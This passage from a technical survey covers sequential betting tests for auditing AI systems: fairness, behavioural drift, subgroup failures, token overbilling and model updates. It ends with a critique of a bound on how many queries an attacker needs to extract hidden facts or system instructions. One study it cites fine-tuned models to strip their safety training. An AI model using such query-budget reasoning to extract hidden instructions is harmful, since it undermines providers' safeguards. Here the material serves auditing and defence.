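Running estimates and mixtures both work because their score cannot grow on average under P0. Betting tests start from that property. The auditor begins with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before each reply, places a bet that would not be profitable on average if the null were true. The capital measures the evidence against the null, because it is unlikely to grow large if the null is true.

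For yes-or-no replies, let p₀ be the probability of "yes" under the null, and let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The auditor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/p₀ and multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(y − p₀).

The stake may depend on earlier replies but not on the one it is about to meet. In Example B, a stake of 0.4 multiplies the capital by 1.2 after a "yes" and by 0.8 after a "no", which are exactly the likelihood ratios of Wald's test. More generally, the stake

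λ = (p₁ − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₀)]

turns the capital into the likelihood ratio of p₁ against p₀. The connection holds in the other direction too. As *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains, any bet whose payoff averages exactly one under a single null distribution is a likelihood ratio for some alternative. An auditor who chooses a stake is therefore choosing a P1, whether or not they think of it that way.

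Such a score is called an e-process. It is nonnegative, is computed from the replies so far, and has an expected value of at most one at every stopping time under every null distribution. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

1. Let the auditor stop when the score first reaches 1/α, or after n replies if that comes sooner. This is a stopping time, so under the null the average score when the auditor stops is at most one.
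2. On every run that reaches 1/α within n replies, the final score is at least 1/α. On all other runs it is at least zero. The average is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α within n replies.
3. That probability is thus at most α for every n, and so it is still at most α when n grows without limit.

The auditor can look at the score after every reply and stop for any reason, since a false alarm requires the score to cross 1/α at some point. They can also change prompts between bets. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) calls this opportunistic betting. The scores from successive bets multiply, so if one auditor ends with a score of 5 and another then reaches 6 on an independent batch of replies, their combined score is 30.

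Many null hypotheses are composite, such as "the 'yes' rate is at most p₀". The bet above needs no change, because it loses money on average at every rate below p₀. When no single bet works against the whole null, the auditor can use the same replies to play a separate game against each distribution in the null and report the smallest capital. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) interprets an e-process for a composite null this way.

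The auditor does not even need formulas for the distributions. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, start with sample outputs from each candidate source and train a classifier to label outputs by source. During the test, the auditor bets on the most frequent label so far against the null source's label. The classifier must give each source's outputs the correct label more often than any other single label, but it can still be wrong more than half the time.

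### How the stake affects speed

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a betting test to certify the reliability of systems made up of several AI agents. Each mission either succeeds or fails. In the paper's simulation, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most 80%, and the test certifies the system when the betting capital reaches 20.

The null must hold for each mission given all the earlier ones. An overall success rate within the limit is not enough, as Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate with a system whose missions either all succeed or all fail, with equal probability. Its overall success rate is 50%, but a test of the null "at most 50%" with a stake of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.5 after each success. The capital passes 20 after eight successes, so half of these systems would receive a certificate. If the null holds at every step,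 the missions need not be independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 streams of 500 missions with a true success rate of exactly 80%, using six stakes from 0.125 to 1.2375. At every stake, at most 4.71% of the streams received a certificate, within the 5% target. The average time to certification ranged from 14.6 missions at the largest stake to 403.9 at the smallest. They attribute this 28-fold difference in detection time to a badly chosen stake.

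None of the simulated systems should have received a certificate, so that reading is mistaken. The two figures are the average times at which false certificates were issued. At the largest stake, each success multiplies the capital by 1.2475 and each failure multiplies it by 0.01. Almost every false certificate therefore comes from an unbroken run of 14 successes at the start. Such a run has probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, which matches the simulated rate.

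A bad stake does harm only if the system's true success rate is above 80%. The next table applies the growth formula to a system that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Stake | Growth per mission (nats) | Average missions to certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0117 | 256 |
| 0.625 (matches 90%) | 0.0367 | 82 |
| 1.2375 | −0.261 | no finite average; under 30% of runs ever certify |

The smallest stake makes the test about three times as slow as the best one. The largest stake looks fastest in the simulation but is the worst choice, because a single failure cancels the gain from about 20 successes. Splitting the initial capital equally among the six stakes would protect against both mistakes. The test would then need at most ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of additional evidence, so it would certify the system after no more than about 130 missions on average.

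Once the capital crosses the threshold, the certificate remains in force regardless of later results. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software, they followed a certified run with 340 consecutive failures, and the certificate was not revoked. This is correct because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the capital ever crosses the threshold. The certificate therefore describes the missions up to the crossing, and an operator who suspects that the system has since deteriorated has to start a new test.

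### The bound for a composite null

The KL bound for one-sided tests also covers composite nulls, as Agrawal and colleagues proved. The divergence in the bound is then the smallest one from the true distribution Q to the null,

KL-inf(Q) = inf D(Q‖P), over all P in the null.

A one-sided test that is certain to stop under Q therefore needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / KL-inf(Q)

queries. A test that is valid for the whole null is also valid for each of its members, so the bound for a simple null applies to every P, and the P with the smallest divergence gives the highest minimum.

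KL-inf can be used to calculate how many more queries a test needs if the null gives the provider some tolerance. Suppose the true "yes" rate is 0.6 and α is 5%. The minimum is 149 queries if the null allows only a rate of 0.5, 232 if it allows any rate up to 0.52, and 588 if it allows any rate up to 0.55. Tolerance also protects honest providers whose rate the auditor has measured slightly wrongly, so it may be worth a somewhat slower test.

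Agrawal and colleagues give conditions under which a test approaches this minimum as α shrinks. The logarithm of its e-process must grow at a rate of at least KL-inf in the long run, and the time it takes to settle near that rate must have a finite average. To show that the second condition is necessary, they construct a test that first discards a number of replies determined by the first observation. This number is always finite, so the test is certain to stop, but the average number discarded is infinite, and so is the average length of the test.

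*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that, for some composite nulls, the best achievable growth rate is smaller than KL-inf. The KL-inf bound still holds in these cases, but it is too low for any test to approach. The two rates are equal for yes-or-no replies when the null is a range of rates that includes its endpoints.

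Ramdas also proves when a one-sided test can be certain to stop under every alternative. There must be a list of events, each involving a finite number of replies, such that every alternative makes at least one event more probable than any null distribution does. One of his examples is easily adapted to an audit in which the null is that an endpoint always returns the same reply, without specifying which one. A single reply gives no evidence against this null, because some version of the null predicts it perfectly. But the event that two replies differ is impossible under the null and possible under every alternative.

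### Differences of unknown size

The KL-inf bound keeps the alternative fixed and lets α shrink. Agrawal and colleagues also study the opposite case, in which α is fixed and the alternatives come ever closer to the null. An auditor is in this position if they want to detect any "yes" rate above 0.5, however small the excess. The average number of queries must then be at least a constant multiple of

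(1/KL-inf) × ln ln(1/KL-inf)

for most alternatives along such a sequence. Roger Farrell proved a result of this kind for a standard family of distributions in 1964, and Agrawal and colleagues extend it to much more general hypotheses. Their argument counts how the test spends its false-alarm allowance.

1. Take a series of alternatives that approach one null distribution, each with a KL divergence several times smaller than the last.
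2. For each alternative, the test has at least a 50% chance of stopping within a certain window of query counts, which is later for smaller divergences. If the alternatives are far enough apart, the windows do not overlap.
3. Under the null distribution, a change of measure shows that the probability of stopping in a window is at least ¼ e^(−2 E[N] D), where E[N] is the average length under that alternative and D is its divergence from the null distribution.
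4. These probabilities add up to at most α. If E[N] × D stayed below some limit, every window would use up a fixed share of the allowance, and enough windows would exceed it. The product therefore has to grow, and the sum over the windows shows that it must grow like ln ln(1/D).

The additional double-logarithmic factor changes little in practice. When the true rate falls from 0.51 to 0.501 against a null of at most 0.5, 1/KL-inf rises a hundredfold, from about 5,000 to 500,000, but its double logarithm rises only from 2.1 to 2.6.

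Auditors avoid the factor if they test against one known alternative or decide beforehand that differences below some size do not matter. Agrawal and colleagues also describe an artificial exception, in which the first observation reveals how large the difference would be if there were one, so the test can be designed for that size alone.

### When the test never stops

One-sided tests cannot accept P0, so at α = 5%, at least 95% of audits of honest providers would run forever. Fellouris and Tartakovsky assume that observations cost nothing under the null. That assumption suits monitoring for a rare fault, but an auditor who pays for every query needs to cap the number of queries.

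As with Wald's test, the cap creates misses but no false alarms, so the auditor should choose the cap with a particular alternative in mind. For the one-sided test of 0.5 against 0.6 at α = 5%, with a cap of 400 queries, the Brownian approximation gives a miss rate between 4% and 5% when the true rate is 0.6. An audit of an honest provider nearly always uses all 400 queries, about three times the average number for the two-sided test.

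The auditor should report a run that reaches the cap as having no verdict, because it has not shown that the provider is honest. Bibaut and colleagues similarly describe a test that never stops as one that does not reject the null. If the true rate is 0.52, for example, the null is false, but the test would still end without a verdict at least 83% of the time.

To clear a provider, the auditor can run a second bet on the same replies, against the hypothesis that the "yes" rate is at least 0.6. The second bet uses the inverse likelihood ratio, and on its own it takes about 147 queries on average if the true rate is 0.5. Stopping when either bet reaches 20 is the same as running Wald's test with thresholds of ±2.996, which takes about 133 queries on average at that rate. Adding the second bet requires the auditor to say in advance which rate would count as a violation.

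## Query budgets for auditing fairness, billing and changes in behaviour

An auditor may not need to know which model an API serves. A regulator may want to know whether a system treats two groups alike, a customer whether the bill is right, and a developer whether an update has made a model worse. Many reply distributions satisfy each of these conditions and many others violate it, so the hypothesis that the condition holds and the hypothesis that it fails are both composite.

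### How tolerance sets the budget

Most of these audits allow some tolerance, because a very small difference between two groups or two model versions is harmless or legal. Changing the tolerance changes the number of queries needed, even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

In the earlier one-sided test, with a true "yes" rate of 0.60 and α at 5%, raising the highest rate under the null from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the minimum from 149 queries to 588. The change halves the distance between the true rate and the nearest null rate, from 0.10 to 0.05. The query count rises about fourfold because the divergence between close hypotheses shrinks with the square of the distance, here from 0.0201 to 0.0051 nats.

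The same square appears in fairness audits. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a model's average decision differs between two groups by more than a tolerance ε. One observation is a pair of decisions, one from each group. The auditor bets that the difference exceeds ε. Since either group could be the favored one, the auditor splits the starting capital between two bets and reports a violation when either half has grown by a factor of 2/α. If the true difference is Δ, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant multiple of

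1/(Δ − ε)² × ln[1/(α(Δ − ε)²)].

Because the constant is unspecified, the formula predicts how the count grows but does not give a budget.

Comparing two groups also takes more queries than testing one rate against a fixed limit, because the auditor knows neither group's rate. In the nearest null distribution, each group's rate differs from its true value by only half the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. When both rates are near one half, this reduces the evidence per query to a quarter. With a true gap of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who queries both groups equally needs about 2,400 queries instead of about 600.

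A tolerance makes it possible to show that a provider complies. If the null hypothesis required exactly equal rates, even a gap of 0.0001 would violate it, and no finite number of queries could rule out every gap that small. With a tolerance of 0.05, a provider whose true gap is 0.01 is 0.04 away from the nearest violation. Widening the tolerance reduces the number of queries needed to establish compliance but increases the number needed to prove a violation.

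### Labels, scores and logits in a fairness audit

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audit small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their null hypothesis is that the gap between men and women is at most 0.05. They measure this gap in two ways. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that receives a positive prediction. Equal opportunity compares these shares only among people who actually earn more than $50,000.

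For each query, the auditor draws one person without replacement from a fixed pool and observes the model's output for that person. The pools come from the Adult dataset and from American Community Survey (ACS) data for California. The test statistic is a generalized likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting pair of group rates with a gap above 0.05 to the best-fitting pair with a gap of 0.05 or less. The auditor reports a violation when the ratio's logarithm reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56, which are Wald's thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. The audit is inconclusive if it reaches 4,000 queries or exhausts the pool before the logarithm reaches either threshold.

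The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for statistical parity. All four networks violate the tolerance. The "robust" networks had 30 rounds of training and the "unstable" ones had one.

| Network | True gap | Labels | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, robust | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, unstable | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, robust | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
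| Adult, unstable | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

These averages include the runs that reached the limit. With labels, every Adult run found the violation, but 25% and 30% of the ACS runs ended without a verdict. The other ACS runs must have taken about 1,800 and 1,730 queries on average.

The tolerance explains most of the difference between the datasets. The robust network's gap on Adult is less than twice its gap on ACS, but the amount by which it exceeds the tolerance is almost three times as large, at 0.122 on Adult and 0.042 on ACS. The square of that ratio is about eight, while the measured ratio with labels is twelve. Some of the remaining difference could come from the groups' approval rates, since decisions vary less from person to person when the rate is far from one half.

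The last two columns are for models that return more than a yes-or-no label. A score is the probability behind the label, and a logit is the same quantity before the model converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Scores are at least as informative as labels when both are used to test the same hypothesis.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues test the gap between the groups' average scores when the model returns scores, and the gap between their average logits when it returns logits. Each gap has its own tolerance. They call these tests proxy audits. Two groups can have equal approval rates but different average logits, so the savings in the table depend partly on the tolerance they set for each gap.

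On ACS, both networks comply with the equal-opportunity criterion, with gaps of 0.020 and 0.009. Audits using labels usually cleared them, after 2,711 and 1,257 queries on average, while audits using scores took only 1,060 and 550. Most audits using logits ended without a verdict, after an average of 3,329 and 2,829 queries. An auditor who has to rule on approval rates can't simply replace labels with whichever output gives the fastest verdict.

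### Running out of people

On Adult, the two networks have equal-opportunity gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, both of which exceed the tolerance. The audits with labels ended without a verdict in 80% and 70% of runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute this to the gaps being close to the tolerance and to the smaller pool, which contains only the 3,362 people with high incomes.

Another cause is that the likelihood ratio treats the pool as a sample from an infinite population. The pool is smaller than the limit of 4,000 queries, so every run without a verdict had queried everyone in it. The auditor then knows the pool's gap exactly, and it is above 0.05, but the test still allows for sampling error that no longer exists. The fixed-sample audit was right every time because it computes the gap for the whole pool.

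Pitsiorlas and colleagues define the pool as the target of the audit, so the auditor could have read the answer directly from it. The inconclusive verdict would make sense only if the auditor wanted to draw conclusions about future applicants.

The runs that reached a verdict did so early. The averages imply that these runs took only about 310 and 460 queries on Adult. All of these verdicts were correct, but a generalized likelihood ratio exaggerates the evidence most when there are few observations.

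Suppose a provider approves half of each group, and an auditor queries the two groups alternately. After five queries, there is a one-in-sixteen chance that the provider has approved everyone from one group and refused everyone from the other. In that case, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.12, so the auditor reports a violation. The false-alarm rate is already 6.25% at the fifth query, above the nominal target of 5% for the whole audit.

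In the experiment, the test wrongly flagged one compliant network on ACS as non-compliant in two of 20 runs. Two false alarms are too few to establish that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe their thresholds as operational and claim no exact error guarantee.

The betting test of Chugg and colleagues guarantees its false-alarm rate. They compared it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Repeating an ordinary permutation test after every batch of data was sometimes faster than the betting test, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate for each new batch restored the guarantee but made the permutation test slower than the betting test.

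They also propose a way to use the evidence left when the budget runs out. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and reports a violation if the capital is at least U/α. With a capital of 8 and α at 5%, the auditor would report a violation 40% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate stays within 5%, provided the auditor draws only once and then stops collecting data. A provider might reasonably object to an accusation that depended on a random draw, so this step seems better suited to internal monitoring than to enforcement.

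### Changes between model versions

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an early test of this kind for language models. An auditor who has certified one version of a model uses it to check whether the deployed version still behaves the same way. For each observation, the auditor sends one prompt to both versions, and an automatic scorer rates each reply from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε.

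The test uses a small neural network φ, which converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. For each prompt, the auditor multiplies the capital by

[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε

and reports a change when the capital reaches 1/α. The auditor trains φ on earlier prompts to make the capital grow as fast as possible. The distance in the null is the largest average difference that any such network could produce. Under the null, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε, and the capital cannot grow on average.

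In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three models to remove the models' safety training and saved each one at ten stages. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even at the stages closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 4%.

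To choose a tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured how far the scores move under changes that an auditor would consider harmless. Changing only the sampling settings of Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, gave a distance of 0.0038. A version tuned to refuse less often gave 0.076. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. The test detected all five versions at the lowest tolerances, but the detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's true distance.

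The tolerance for translation was 0.0072, the difference between Llama 3 prompted with worked examples and without them. After 100 prompts, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, which translates much better, in nearly all of 32 runs.

A limit on how fast the capital can grow explains part of this pattern. If the true distance is D, the logarithm of the capital grows by at most D − ε per prompt on average, so the test needs at least ln(1/α)/(D − ε) prompts. For the less restrictive version of Llama 3 at α = 5%, this minimum is 41 prompts with a tolerance ε of 0.0038 and 115 with a tolerance of 0.05. Real audits take longer because φ has to be trained and because replies vary.

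When D barely exceeds ε, this random variation can cancel the growth, and the test may never stop even though the null is false. The proof that the test always detects a change assumes that the growth stays sufficiently positive. An auditor should therefore set ε somewhat below the smallest change that matters.

### Searching for a failing subgroup

A model can perform well on average but badly on some subgroups of inputs. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor search for such a subgroup and change the search after every result. The null hypothesis is that the model reaches a target accuracy q on every subgroup above a minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in their experiments. Each observation consists of a case the auditor picks from a suspicious subgroup and a judgment of whether the model handled it correctly.

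In the simplest version, the statistic is the likelihood ratio for an accuracy somewhat below q against an accuracy of q. The auditor reports a failure when this ratio reaches 1/α. The auditor can switch subgroups between bets because every subgroup meets the target under the null hypothesis.

The method was applied to a system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The target was 83%, so an audit of the overall rate alone would have missed any category that fell below it.

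The KL bound gives the minimum number of cases needed by an auditor who already knows which subgroup to test. With a target accuracy of 83% and α at 5%, that minimum is about 20 cases if the subgroup's accuracy is 60%, and about 147 if it is 75%. In a separate experiment on science questions, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues deliberately degraded the model's answers in chemistry. An auditor who knew the failing subgroup needed 15 to 25 observations.

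Other auditors must use some of their cases to find the failing subgroup. If they bet from the start, they may lose most of their capital before they find it. The version of the test that performed best therefore divides the capital among many possible starting times, and it estimates the failure rate as it goes. An equal division among 50 starting times adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the 3.0 nats that a 5% false-alarm rate already requires. That is a large addition for a short audit, but it protects the capital for later bets from early losses.

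Showing that a system passes requires a separate test. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will settle on failing subgroups within a budget of m observations. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this null before observation m, because its chance of passing a sound system before then is at most α. Even if the results so far are good, the auditor might still find a failure in the remaining observations.

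Evidence for a pass thus begins to count at budget m at the earliest. If the target is 83% and the model is right on 93% of the cases the auditor picks from then on, the test needs at least 69 more cases on average. An audit is inconclusive if its cases run out before it reaches either threshold.

A pass also depends on how well the auditor searched. In the experiments, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. These passes were not statistical errors, because the null hypothesis concerned only that auditor's strategy. To conclude that the system has no failing subgroup, the auditor would need a large enough m and a strategy that is certain to find such a subgroup eventually if it exists.

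### Checking the bill

Most providers charge for each token, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider whose model wrote "Morocco" as one token could report it as "Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for this kind of overcharging. The null hypothesis is that the provider reports the tokens the model generated, and the alternative is that it reports more on average, by any method that leaves the text unchanged.

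Each observation consists of a prompt, the text of the reply and the reported tokens. The auditor computes E, the reported number of tokens minus an estimate of how many the model uses on average to write that exact text. The auditor then multiplies the capital by 1 + λE and accuses the provider when the capital exceeds 1/α. If the provider is honest, E averages zero, because the estimate is unbiased. Errors in individual estimates slow the test down but do not make false accusations more likely.

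The estimate needs the model's next-token probabilities, so the audit is not strictly black-box. The auditor uses these probabilities to generate the same text repeatedly, blocking every token that would lead to different text, and reweights the results to correct for the blocking. An auditor can do this if the provider serves an openly available model or a regulator requires the provider to give access, but a customer of a proprietary model who sees only the replies and the bill cannot.

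Velasco and colleagues simulated providers serving three small models and stopped each audit after 100 replies. With α at 5%, they ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, and none produced a false accusation. For any one model, that is compatible with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 2%. They also simulated providers that split one, two or three tokens per reply, either at random or only where the result would still look plausible. The test detected these providers within about 70 replies.

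For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the stake λ was 0.07. If the provider adds an average of one token per reply, the logarithm of the capital grows by at most ln 1.07 per reply, so the test needs at least 44 replies on average. With three added tokens, the minimum is 16. These figures depend on the number of added tokens, not on the percentage increase in the bill, which is only 0.5% when one token is added to a 200-token reply.

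A more cautious provider could add one token to every tenth reply. The minimum would then rise to about 430 replies, more than four times the 100 in the experiment. A larger stake λ would speed up detection, but λ has to be small enough that no honest reply could make the capital negative. Velasco and colleagues chose λ from 400 sample replies and left a margin of 10%.

This null has no tolerance because honest reporting is a precise standard. If a regulator ignored an average excess of up to half a token, the minimum number of replies for a provider adding one token would roughly double, from 44 to 87 with the same stake.

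### When people have to label the replies

In many audits, human judgments are harder to obtain than model replies, so the budget that matters is the number of human labels. For example, a developer who updates a model can run the old and new versions on thousands of inputs, but may need an expert to decide which answers are correct.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests whether an update has made a model less accurate. Each observation is an input that both the old and new versions have answered. Inputs on which they give the same answer cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy, so the auditor requests labels only where the answers differ. The auditor can declare the update safe, meaning that accuracy has not fallen by ε or more, or declare a regression, meaning that accuracy has fallen. If the versions disagree on less than a share ε of inputs, the update is safe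 whatever the correct answers are, and the auditor needs no labels.

When the two versions disagree more often, the problem can reduce to Example B. Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs, one of them is right each time, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The old version is then right in 50% of the disagreements if the two are equally accurate, and in 60% if the new version is two points worse. With 5% error rates, the KL bound requires at least 130 labels on average to clear an update that has not changed the accuracy. An auditor who labels inputs at random, without first checking whether the versions disagree, would need about 1,300, because nine labels in ten would carry no information.

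Balachandran proves a general lower bound of this form. If the versions disagree on a share ρ of inputs, with ρ at least 2ε, the expected number of labels is at least

ρ²/(4ε²) × ln[1/(2.4δ)],

where δ is the permitted error rate. For an auditor who cannot see the disagreements, ρ replaces ρ². The constant is loose. In the example above the formula gives only 13 labels, a tenth of the KL bound for that pair of hypotheses. It is more useful for its scaling, since it implies that halving the tolerance quadruples the labels.

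The test maintains a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and this interval remains valid after every label. The auditor declares the update safe when the whole interval is below ε, and a regression when the whole interval is above zero. In experiments on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for random labeling. The interval missed the true change in 0.02% of audits, against a target of 5%, so the test was much more conservative than it had to be.

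An automatic judge can help choose which disagreements to label, and even a bad judge does not invalidate the verdict. The auditor must decide whether to request a label before learning anything about the outcome. If a team labels an input because a user complained about the answer, the guarantee no longer holds.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use the judge to predict the labels as well. Their developer chooses among three verdicts: accuracy has improved by more than the tolerance, worsened by more than the tolerance, or stayed within it. Each observation is a randomly drawn prompt with a human label, which is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The statistic is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, corrected by the judge's error on the labeled prompt, with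 more weight given to prompts that the developer rarely draws. The developer runs four bets on this statistic in parallel and rejects a bet's null hypothesis when its capital reaches 2/α.

For these tests, the lower bound takes a new form. A test that correctly declares an improvement with probability 1 − β needs, on average, at least

[(1 − β) ln(1/α) − ln 2] / G

draws, where G is the fastest rate at which any choice of drawing probabilities lets the logarithm of the capital grow. G takes the place of the KL divergence, and a better judge can raise it. The bound counts draws instead of labels. A prompt that comes up twice needs only one label, so the number of labels can be smaller, although the difference is slight when the pool is large.

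The usual method, labelling the prompts on which the judge is uncertain, minimizes the variance of the estimate but can fail badly in a sequential test. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, the developer rarely labels that prompt. When the developer does label it and the judge is wrong, the correction is large and has a high weight. The bet must be small enough that this outcome would not use up the capital, so the capital grows slowly even if the judge never makes such a mistake. The optimal design labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the label could fall below the judge's prediction.

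Zhou, Xie and Liu compared the designs on simulated pools of 3,000 prompts, with a tolerance of five percentage points and α at 5%. Their method needed between 23 and 159 labels when the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of prompts, and between 128 and 1,535 when every pair of answers differed, as can happen with free text. The highest figure was for an improvement of seven points, only two beyond the tolerance, and a judge that was 84% accurate. With a 99.9% accurate judge, the same decision took 518 labels. The variance-minimizing design needed more labels with the more accurate judge, 2,743 at 99.9% accuracy compared with 1,426 at 93%.

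They also tested the hardest case, in which the true change equals the tolerance. Their method made one wrong decision in 5,000 runs. In most of these runs, unlike in the fairness audit on Adult, it labeled every prompt on which the versions differed, which gave the exact answer.

When the improvement is close to the tolerance, even the optimal design saves little labeling. On EVOUNA, a collection of questions with human judgments of the answers, the improvement exceeded the tolerance by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points in four of the 16 decisions. For these four, labeling every question on which the answers differed would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels as the optimal design.

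## Query budgets in attacks: the bits-leaked-per-query bound

Attackers pay for queries too, and a provider can limit how many each account sends. A formula for the minimum number of queries an attack needs would help the provider set that limit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025), a NeurIPS spotlight paper, proposed one. Its lower bound is false for yes-or-no questions, although weaker versions hold for other targets.

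### The claim

The attacker wants to learn a target property T, such as a yes-or-no fact about the model or the text of its hidden instructions. For each query, the API returns Z, which consists of the reply and possibly its log probabilities or the model's written reasoning. The leakage I(Z;T) is the mutual information between Z and T, in bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least

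log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries, even if each prompt depends on the earlier replies. Their second theorem is an upper bound for a target with two equally likely values. It states that a sequential probability ratio test needs no more than this number on average, plus a constant. If both theorems were true, the formula would give the cost of the best attack almost exactly. With a leakage of 0.1 bits and a 1% error rate, for example, it gives 66 queries, and doubling the leakage halves the number to 33.

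*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), published by the researchers' university, MBZUAI, promotes the formula as a practical tool. It suggests that a provider who reveals more per reply can compensate with stricter rate limits and less random replies.

### A counterexample

In Example A, where "yes" has probability 0.9 under P1 and 0.1 under P0, one reply has a mutual information of 0.531 bits. For a 1% error rate the formula gives 6.64/0.531, or 12.5 queries. But a majority vote over five replies is wrong only if at least three of them mislead, which happens with probability

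10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

An attacker therefore needs at most five queries, fewer than half the supposed minimum.

The formula also fails for an attacker who accepts a 50% error rate. In Example B, where the "yes" rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the leakage is 0.0073 bits and the formula gives a minimum of 137 queries, but tossing a coin achieves that rate with none.

At the other extreme, a reply that reveals a yes-or-no fact with certainty leaks one bit, the most possible for such a fact. The formula still gives seven queries for a 1% error rate and 20 for one in a million, although the attacker knows the answer after the first query.

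### What Fano's inequality gives

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the uncertainty that remains after it. Suppose that T has K possible values and that the guess is wrong with probability ε. Someone who knows the guess could settle the matter in two steps:

1. Ask whether the guess is right. The uncertainty about this is h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂[1/(1 − ε)], called the binary entropy.
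2. If it is wrong, ask which of the other K − 1 values is true. This is necessary only a fraction ε of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most log₂(K − 1).

The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1), and the replies must have removed the rest. For two equally likely values, the initial uncertainty is one bit and the second step disappears, because only one other value is left. If each query provides at most I bits, this gives

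N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

For Example A, this is the entropy bound from earlier: 1.7 queries at a 1% error rate, and never more than 1.9.

Kaneko and Baldwin state Fano's inequality correctly, then observe that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), which is true for a yes-or-no target and an error rate below one half. They conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε), but their observation implies only that N × I is at least the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no target and a 1% error rate, that lower bound is 1 − 6.64 = −5.64 bits, which any number of queries satisfies.

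In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) recommend the full form of the inequality, with h(ε), for the two-value case. The usual simplified form is meaningless there because it gives a negative lower bound on the information.

### Three definitions of leakage

The proof of the upper bound has a different mistake, which is that Kaneko and Baldwin define I(Z;T) inconsistently. At the start of the paper, it is ordinary mutual information. In the proof sketch, it is half the sum of the KL divergences D(P1‖P0) and D(P0‖P1). In the appendix, it is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reply, which equals D(P1‖P0) when P1 is true. The NeurIPS version still contains all three definitions.

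The table applies each definition to Examples A and B and to the earlier case of a behavior that occurs in 10% of replies under P1 and 1% under P0. The last row is the KL bound.

| | Example A | Example B | 10% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.531 | 0.0073 | 0.032 |
| Half the sum of the KL divergences (bits) | 2.536 | 0.0292 | 0.156 |
| KL divergence when P1 is true (bits) | 2.536 | 0.0290 | 0.208 |
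| Formula at 1% error, with mutual information | 12.5 | 910 | 205 |
| Formula at 1% error, with half the sum | 2.6 | 227 | 43 |
| Formula at 1% error, with KL divergence | 2.6 | 229 | 32 |
| KL bound when P1 is true, 1% errors | 2.6 | 224 | 31 |

The formula is close to Wald's result with KL divergence in the denominator, but it gives four to seven times too many queries with mutual information there instead.

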